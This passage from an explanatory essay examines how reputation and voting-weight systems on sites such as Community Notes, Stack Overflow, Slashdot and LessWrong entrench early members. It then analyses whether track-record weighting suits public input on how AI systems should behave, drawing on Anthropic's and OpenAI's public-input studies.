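Contributors also have to earn their influence. Twitter started new contributors at a "Rating Impact" of zero and required them to reach five before they could write notes. Contributors who repeatedly write unhelpful notes can temporarily lose that ability. According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, ratings from people with a good record carry more weight. Ratings generally count towards that record only if made before the note's status is known, so that people can't improve their record by agreeing with a settled result.

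But according to Social Media Today, raters gain Rating Impact when a note ends up with the status they gave it and lose it when the note gets the opposite status. Someone who was right while most others were wrong therefore loses influence. Early raters also help decide the results used to judge later raters. This could bring back cumulative advantage, although bridging makes it harder for like-minded raters to decide those results alone.

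Community Notes is a rare example of a site taking back powers it had given its earliest members. At first, only new contributors had to earn the ability to write notes. In a statement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the programme said this requirement had improved the average note so much that it would now apply to everyone. Early contributors could keep writing only if their ratings or notes had already earned them the ability. The statement gave no figure for the improvement.

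Most notes never appear because they need broad agreement first. Columbia Journalism Review looked at almost two million notes and found that the vast majority stayed in the "Needs More Ratings" category. On a question-and-answer site, an equally demanding rule for closing questions would leave many bad ones open, which might suit the student but not the curators.

It can also discourage contributors. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, says in its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) that many notes get few or no ratings and that contributors rarely see their efforts make a difference. ISD recommends achievements and contributor levels with tangible benefits. If those levels brought lasting powers, Community Notes would have something like Stack Overflow's tiered privileges.

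### Letting points expire

Slashdot's moderation points expire, and so does level 3 on Discourse. A site could apply the same idea to reputation itself by letting every point lose value over time:

reputation = sum of *p* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *p* is the number of points a vote earned, *t* is how many years ago the vote was cast, and *h* is the half-life, the time a point takes to lose half its value. With a half-life of one year, an upvote worth 10 points today would be worth 5 next year and 2.5 the year after.

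In the earlier example, Ruth and Omar each wrote 200 answers, and every answer earned one upvote every two years. The table compares their scores without expiry and under three expiry rules.

| Rule | Ruth's points | Omar's points | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 11,000 | 1,000 | Ruth, 11 to 1 |
| Points halve each year from the date of the vote | 1,442 | 662 | Ruth, 2.2 to 1 |
| Only votes from the past year count | 1,000 | 750 | Ruth, 1.3 to 1 |
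| Points halve each year from the date of the post | 6 | 420 | Omar, 74 to 1 |

If points lose half their value each year after the vote, Ruth stays ahead of the newer member because her old answers keep earning new points. Under this rule, an answer that has earned 5 points a year for *x* years is worth 5 × (1 − 2^(−*x*)) / ln 2 points, which levels off at about 7.2. Her answers are all worth nearly that much, while the newer member's average 3.3.

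If neither wrote anything more, Ruth's lead would shrink to 7% in three years, whereas without expiry she would have 3.5 times as many points as the other member. But she would keep her 1,442 points for as long as people kept voting for her answers, even if she never visited again. Expiry from the date of the vote therefore helps newcomers catch up but does not remove power from people who have left.

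Expiring points from the date of the post does remove the early member's advantage. After *x* years, the same answer is worth 5*x* × 2^(−*x*) points, so one from eleven years ago adds less than 0.03. The early member's answers are still as useful as the later member's, though, so a site might display a permanent score for help given and use a separate, expiring score to grant powers.

Expiry would also force the site to lower its thresholds, because otherwise it could shrink the group of curators it was meant to open to newcomers. If points had a one-year half-life, a member would need to earn about 2,080 points every year to stay at 3,000. Ordinary members in the early years earned 27.5 points per answer, and at that rate a member would need to write about 76 answers a year. If Stack Overflow continued to get 969 questions a month, and each got one such answer, those answers could keep only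 about 150 people above 3,000 points.

### Weights that grow more slowly than points

Sites could instead keep every point but give each additional one less influence. If a member's weight is the square root of their reputation, Ruth's weight is 105 and Omar's is 32, so her weight is 3.3 times his instead of 11 times. With a logarithm, log₁₀(1 + reputation), their weights are 4.0 and 3.0. With a cap at 1,000 points, similar to Slashdot's cap on karma, their weights are equal.

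Stack Overflow already limits each person to one close vote per question, but Omar has none because his reputation is below the threshold. Graded weights would let him take part before he reached it. If closing a question required a total weight of 200 under the square-root rule, two members with Ruth's reputation or seven with Omar's could close it.

Square-root and logarithmic weights reward people for splitting their points between accounts. One account with 10,000 points has a square-root weight of 100, while a hundred accounts with 100 points each have a total weight of 1,000. With logarithmic weights, the same split multiplies the total weight by 50. Weights proportional to points give no such advantage, but they favour early members most. A site that uses slower-growing weights therefore needs a reliable way to detect people with several accounts.

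### Term limits and random selection

Neither term limits nor random selection needs a formula for reputation. With term limits, curators would stand down after a fixed time. With random selection, as on Slashdot, the software would pick curators from everyone eligible.

Designs that limit the advantage of early members differ in how well they prevent a group from keeping control. Take a site with 100 places for curators and 1,000 eligible members, 200 of whom joined early. If members elect curators under a term limit that makes them sit out a year after each year of service, the early members could still fill every place indefinitely by alternating between two groups of 100. A random draw from all eligible members would give early members 20 places on average.

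A random draw still favors early members if they are overrepresented among those eligible. If members needed 3,000 points to enter and early members were 60% of those who qualified, early members would get about 60% of the places. Slashdot avoided much of this problem by requiring only neutral karma.

Term limits preserve experience better than random selection does. A curator who serves for a year can learn the rules and recognise common duplicates, while Slashdot's median moderator made seven decisions in two months. That may be enough practice for judging whether a comment is insightful, but a curator is unlikely to know that someone answered a question in 2011 without having spent a long time on the site. A sensible compromise might let anyone, including veterans, propose a duplicate and have a randomly chosen group decide whether the older answer solves the problem.

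### Keeping out fake accounts

Any rule that makes it easier for newcomers to gain power also makes it easier for one person with many accounts to do so. If someone adds 1,000 fake accounts to a pool of 1,000 real members, about half the curators in a random draw will be fake. Making points expire would also help the attacker, because a newly bought record would count for more than an honest old one.

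The existing designs all keep some barrier for this reason. Discourse counts likes from different people on different days, so two friends can't promote each other. Twitter required a verified phone number and an account at least six months old for Community Notes. Slashdot shut out its newest accounts, and Malda thought a wait of a few weeks would also give people time to understand the site.

A fixed waiting period treats early and late members equally, whereas a points requirement favors early members if points become harder to earn. On Slashdot, the wait to review moderators' decisions depends on how fast the site grows, because only the oldest 92.5% of accounts are eligible. A new account qualifies once the total number of accounts has risen by about 8%, and might never qualify if the site has stopped growing.

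Researchers have measured results for Slashdot and Community Notes, but not separately for early and late members. Discourse and Codidact use their designs, but the evidence on them is mainly their makers' opinions and members' complaints. Expiring reputation, square-root weights and term limits for curators are only proposals here, and the calculations can't show how people would respond to them.

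A contributor to Codidact's discussion suggested an easy way to compare several possible rules, which is to apply them to the site's existing records and calculate how long members would have taken to earn each ability. Stack Overflow could do the same for each year's new members since 2008. This would show which rules favoured early members given what everyone actually did, but not how different rules would have changed what people did. People who knew their points would expire might have answered more questions, or might never have started.

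## 2023–2026: Track records in public input on AI behaviour

AI companies have begun asking the public how their systems should behave, for example whether a chatbot should take sides on a political question. They could give everyone an equal say, or they could use track-record weighting, which gives more weight to people whose earlier contributions others judged well. Stack Overflow's 3,000-point threshold for close votes is a crude version of this.

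Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed accounts of such processes, and neither company describes weighting anyone by track record.

### How companies have counted people

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a chatbot on a "constitution", a written list of principles, based on public input. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree or disagree with other people's.

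All participants had the same ability to vote, but the researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot study without this filter had produced poor data. Participants also had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. This was a kind of privilege threshold, though a very low one, and people who joined late could reach it as quickly as those who joined early.

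The researchers had far more influence than any participant. They cut 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet. They then kept enough of the most widely supported statements to cover 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. The public constitution and Anthropic's shared only about half of their concepts, so asking the public changed the content.

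OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting AI rules democratically. OpenAI later ran its own study, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their ranking. Researchers, sometimes with the help of an AI model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

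Someone who reviewed 20 prompts supplied four times as many rankings as someone who reviewed five, but this wasn't track-record weighting because nobody judged the quality of the earlier rankings. OpenAI made the final decisions in an internal review, adopting some proposals and postponing or rejecting others.

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released more data from the same participants, who had also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, calculate how much each criterion adds to an answer's score as

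contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Participants could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated. If one of them gave her own criterion a 10, it would contribute 10 × 1 = 10, the same as the criterion that 16 people rated. A process can therefore ignore track records and still give people unequal influence. The researchers filtered for quality by removing unusable criteria, such as "+1", but did not remove the people who wrote them.

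Newer projects have mostly tried to make the sample larger or more representative. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed representative samples from five countries, totalling 15,000 people. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, built their data from an existing values survey that is representative of each country it covers.

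Two proposals would give the public more than an advisory role, and neither depends on a track record. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, wants a council of 100 randomly selected citizens to choose constitutions for AI models that the US government buys. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

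The weight given to each person's input will matter a great deal if a company or government ever binds itself to what the public decides. For now, companies can ignore the result, so one could reasonably object that the weights are a minor matter. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions without any political accountability.

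### An experiment with unequal votes

One team with an OpenAI grant tested what happens when some people have more voting power. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) asked 114 Americans how an AI model should interpret political videos. Participants could choose to keep the current model, add more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

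The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. In two groups, everyone had the same number of voting tokens. In the other two, a fifth of the people held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. Each of these people therefore had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others.

One group of each kind used quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent. If everyone spent all their tokens on one option, each early adopter would have 4 times as many votes as another participant, instead of 16 times as many. The early adopters would still cast half of the votes, since there were four other people for each of them.

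Adding more facts was the most popular option in all four groups. Sharma and her co-authors report that early adopters influenced the outcome by narrowing the gap between the emotion and feedback options. But their figures are averages of how each person divided their tokens, so an early adopter counts the same as anyone else. The differences are also small for groups of 27 to 30 people. Without quadratic voting, the gap was 10 percentage points with equal power and 5 with unequal power, a difference that could easily be chance.

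The results were clearer on how people felt about the process. Those with equal power rated it significantly higher for political equality. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the team's finding that people consider an equal say more democratic and fair. Yet average satisfaction was highest in the group that combined quadratic voting with unequal power, at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for quadratic voting with equal power. Participants didn't know which group they were in, so some may not have realised how unequal their votes were.

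This study comes closest to testing whether early members become entrenched in norm input, meaning the views that people give on how AI should behave, but it is not a very close test. The researchers assigned the extra power instead of letting people earn it, and each group voted only once, so a lead could not grow. There appears to be no published trial in which people earned more weight in norm input over several rounds.

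### Data labellers and forum votes

Track records are more common in data labelling for AI systems than in public input on AI behaviour. People make mistakes when they mark which medical scans show a tumour, so a company may show each scan to several people and give more weight to the answers of those who are more reliable. It can measure reliability by mixing in scans whose correct labels it already knows. Someone who labels 90 out of 100 of these correctly would then get more weight than someone who labels 60 correctly.

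When there are no known answers to check against, the company can estimate labellers' reliability from how often they agree with one another. This is riskier because three careless labellers who make the same mistake will make a careful fourth look unreliable. If they are judging a tumour, though, a biopsy can eventually show who was right.

LessWrong, a discussion forum with many posts about AI, weights votes by karma, its version of reputation. Members can cast a normal vote or hold the button down for a strong one. The site's guide, by jimrandomh and others, lists the weight of each.

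| Karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weights grow much more slowly than karma. A strong vote from a member with 10,000 karma counts only 1.5 times as much as one from a member with 1,000. Still, a single strong vote from a member at the top of the scale can cancel 16 from newcomers.

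The Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site, has a similar system, and its members have argued about it for years. In *Revisiting the karma system*, a member worries that a small group decides which posts people see and that this worsens groupthink. His own strong vote was worth 5 points and would soon be worth 6, although he had written fewer than a dozen posts. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, another member supports scaling votes but thinks a gap between 2 points for a newcomer and 8 for a veteran is too wide. A commenter on that post credits weighted votes with keeping moderation sustainable.

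In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a member who had been avoiding the forum because of its many newcomers defends weighted votes more frankly, saying that they help maintain the existing culture and stop it from "regressing to the internet mean". That is a legitimate aim for a forum, because people who dislike its culture can go elsewhere. It is much harder to justify in rules for an AI system used by hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no part in the culture the weights would preserve.

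### The case for weighting

Weighting has a strong mathematical argument behind it when a question has a right answer. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out a result that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. A group has to choose between two answers that are equally likely to be right, and its members make their mistakes independently. If each person's chance *p* of being right is known, the group is most likely to choose correctly when it gives each vote a weight of

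weight = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

To see why, take one voter who is right 90% of the time and five who are right 60% of the time. The first is nine times as likely to vote for an answer if it is right as if it is wrong. For each of the others, the figure is 1.5. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so five of them who agree provide evidence of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is less than 9 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

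- One voter at 0.9 has a weight of log(9) = 2.20.
- Five voters at 0.6 have a total weight of 5 × log(1.5) = 2.03.

The group should therefore follow the one against the five, since the one has a 54% chance of being right when they disagree. If a sixth voter at 0.6 joined the five, the group should follow them instead. Over many questions, the original six would be right 90% of the time with the best weights, compared with 77% if they had equal votes and settled ties by coin toss.

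In practice the group has to estimate *p* from each voter's record. Someone who has been right three times out of three has an estimated *p* of 1, which gives an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that no single rule is best for every set of abilities. For short records they analyse a more cautious weight of *p* − ½, using the estimated *p*. That gives the voter at 0.9 a weight of 0.4 and the five at 0.6 a total of 0.5, so the five now win.

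Another approach starts from an assumption about how able people usually are. A simple version adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record. The table applies this version to people who have each been right 90% of the time.

| Record | Estimated *p* | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 right out of 10 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 90 right out of 100 | 0.89 | 2.11 |
| 900 right out of 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.19 |

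A longer record gives early members more weight, but the gain soon becomes small, since someone with 1,000 answers has only 4% more weight than someone with 100. The mathematics supports weighting people by how often they are right, but gives very little support for rewarding long membership.

Estimates can also be wrong because the people judging the record are fallible. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a judge who is right with probability *q* and perceives a voter's ability as *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). A judge who is right 90% of the time would see the voter at 0.9 as 0.82 and the five voters at 0.6 as 0.58. The expert's weight would then be 1.52 and the five voters' combined weight 1.61, so the five would outvote the expert even with a judge this accurate. On a site where members rate each other, poor judges narrow the perceived gap between experts and everyone else further.

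The independence assumption is often wrong too. If four of the five voters copied the fifth, the group should count all five votes as one, because the copies add no evidence. Members who joined a community at the same time, read the same posts and learned its norms from each other are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) examines a related result, that a large majority is almost certainly right if its voters are independent and better than chance. This conclusion holds almost always or almost never, depending on the evidence about voters' ability. The paper extends the analysis to votes weighted only roughly by ability. Weighting therefore still requires some independent reason to believe that people are better than chance at the question.

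### What it means to be right about a norm

A chatbot could answer a question about abortion by giving its own opinion or by setting out both sides. Someone who prefers the second answer hasn't made a mistake that an expert could correct, so it is unclear what her chance of being "right" would be.

Some people may have better moral judgement than others, and a nurse who has cared for suicidal patients can probably teach others something about how a chatbot should talk to such patients. But to give her vote more weight for that reason, a company would need correct answers to check her judgement against, and it wouldn't need to ask the public if it already had them.

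The obvious substitute is to measure how often a person agrees with the majority. Under the formula, however, anyone who agrees less than half the time gets a negative weight. That makes sense for facts, since if a person is usually wrong about which scans show tumours, the group should believe the opposite of what she says. But with norms, a company would count a persistent dissenter's vote in favour of the rule she opposes.

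A person's agreement with the majority can also change when majority opinion does. OpenAI reported that many of its grant teams found public opinion changing often, sometimes from day to day. If a majority later adopted a view it had once rejected, the people who had held that view from the start would have the worst records.

People can also disagree without being careless. When Hitzig and colleagues used the crowd's own criteria to score pairs of answers, participants preferred the higher-scoring one only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers observe that people judging such answers rarely consider correctness alone, because they also weigh values such as caution and helpfulness against each other.

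A company could instead measure how carefully people take part, for example by checking whether they follow the instructions and give reasons. This measure wouldn't depend on which side they take, but it would probably favour educated people and fluent writers, much as Stack Overflow's system may favour fluent writers of English.

Huang and colleagues base their case for equal votes on an argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He thinks the task is to find principles that people widely accept as fair, rather than the true moral theory, and to do so through a process that gives no side an arbitrary advantage. Under this standard, a record of being right about facts might justify giving someone's vote extra weight, but a record of siding with the majority would not.

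### A majority that rewards itself

If a community rewards agreement with the majority, a lead in numbers can turn into a lasting lead in power. Suppose 100 people each start with a voting weight of 1, and 60 favour rule A while 40 favour rule B. They vote ten times on questions that divide them the same way, and after each vote the weight of everyone on the winning side grows by 10%.

A wins every time. After ten rounds, each of A's supporters has a weight of 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, so their combined weight is 156, while B's supporters still have 40. A's share of the weight has grown from 60% to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind and there has been no evidence that A's supporters have better judgement.

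Then 100 newcomers join with a weight of 1 each, and 70 of them favour B.

| | Supporters of A | Supporters of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Weight after ten rounds | 156 | 40 | 80% |
| People after the newcomers join | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| Weight after the newcomers join | 186 | 110 | 63% |

A clear majority of people now support B, but A wins the vote. A's supporters, including the 30 newcomers who agreed with them, gain another 10% for winning, and A's share rises to 65%. With these weights, B needs about 290 newcomers who divide 70–30 in its favour, compared with just over 50 if votes were equal.

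A keeps its lead over the 110 supporters of B at any growth rate above about 3% a round, not only at 10%. Even if nobody's vote could count for more than two, A would still win with 58% of the weight. LessWrong's normal votes have the same range, though LessWrong doesn't reward members for voting with the majority.

This result depends on the same people winning each time. If the sides changed from question to question, so that everyone won six rounds out of ten, each of the original 100 would have a weight of 1.77. B would then win by 141 to 136 after the newcomers joined. Earlier members would still count for more than newer ones, but no faction would control the outcome. The danger is therefore greatest when people divide the same way on many questions, as they often do in politics.

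Real people might behave differently than this calculation assumes. B's supporters might leave after losing a few rounds, which would further strengthen A's position, or they might vote for A just to gain weight. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility in a real process for gathering input on norms.

### Weighting only factual claims

One way to keep the benefits of weighting is to apply it only to questions that have right answers. For example, deciding whether a chatbot should write political adverts for particular groups of voters involves predicting whether people would use it for mass manipulation, and judging how much manipulation to accept in return for letting people use the tool freely. People with a good record of predicting misuse could have more weight on the prediction, while everyone had an equal vote on how much manipulation to accept.

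OpenAI's review process considered both participants' preferences and risks that they couldn't see from individual prompts, including mass manipulation and the chance that a model misjudges what a user intends. But OpenAI's staff judged those risks themselves. A weighted panel of outside forecasters could at least show the public how it had reached its estimate.

The division only works if somebody decides which questions are factual, and whoever decides gains a lot of power. "Would this answer harm the user?" is partly a question about values, because two people who agree on everything that would happen may still disagree on whether it counts as harm. If the highly weighted members could classify the question as factual, they could also decide what counts as harm.

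Feedback may also take years to arrive, or never arrive. If a company adopts a cautious rule and no manipulation follows, people who predicted manipulation can claim the rule prevented it. Track records would therefore be most reliable for short-term, measurable predictions, such as how often users will complain. No published trial of public input on AI behaviour seems to weight factual judgements by track record while counting everyone's preferences equally.

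### Weighting as a defence against fake accounts

The 100 newcomers who mostly favoured B could have been fake accounts, and no one could tell from the vote count alone. Supporters of track-record weighting can argue that it protects a community from being taken over in an afternoon.

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that govern themselves with digital tokens, use a similar defence. Members usually have votes in proportion to the tokens they own, so somebody can borrow a huge number for a few seconds to swing a vote. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes time-weighted voting, which limits such attacks by giving more power to tokens that people have held for longer. This also gives more power to the earliest members.

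Some designs go further and give a vote only to people who have already contributed something useful. *SoK* (2022), a review of how blockchain projects govern themselves, calls this "meritocratic suffrage". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that people have explored community governance of AI alignment but not put it into practice, so these designs provide no evidence about public input on AI behaviour.

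In the example, weighting isn't much of an obstacle to a determined cheat. Before the newcomers join, B would need 21 fake supporters to win with equal votes and 116 with weighted votes, a small difference for someone who creates accounts automatically. The cheat could also open accounts early, have them vote with the majority for ten rounds and then switch sides. Each would have a weight of 2.59, so 45 would be enough. An honest newcomer who favours B can't do the same without voting against her own views for ten rounds.

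Checking that each participant is a real person deals with the problem more directly. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project found their participants through a survey company, and the team that tested unequal votes used a similar service. Such companies can be fooled, and people who sign up for surveys may not be typical. But organisers who choose whom to invite avoid a difficulty faced by open websites like Stack Overflow, which let in whoever turns up.

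### Rewarding agreement across groups

A process can also protect minorities by favouring rules that different groups accept. The software in the 2023 Anthropic project sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then ranked each statement by

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 50% of the other would score 0.45, while one with 80% support in both would score 0.64. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in each group.

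Each group's share counted equally, so a person in the smaller group had nearly twice as much effect on the score as a person in the larger one, other things being equal. This is another form of unequal influence, but it favours the smaller group and doesn't increase with time.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. As with Community Notes, the formula protects only minorities that the software detects. One of OpenAI's grant teams, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines with over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. Yet every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. They lost each time, and dividing participants by party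 hid them as a minority.

Requiring agreement across groups would prevent the supporters of rule A from imposing it in the earlier example. If each side unanimously rejected the other's rule, both rules would score zero, however much weight A's supporters had built up. But A's supporters could regain some of their early advantage if the process also weighted people by their past ratings, as Community Notes does.

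When neither rule passes, the existing arrangement stays in force. This is usually the company's own default, so the advantage of being first would go to the developer instead of the early voters. To address this, members of Frazier's proposed council would serve for two years, and each new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions the last one chose.
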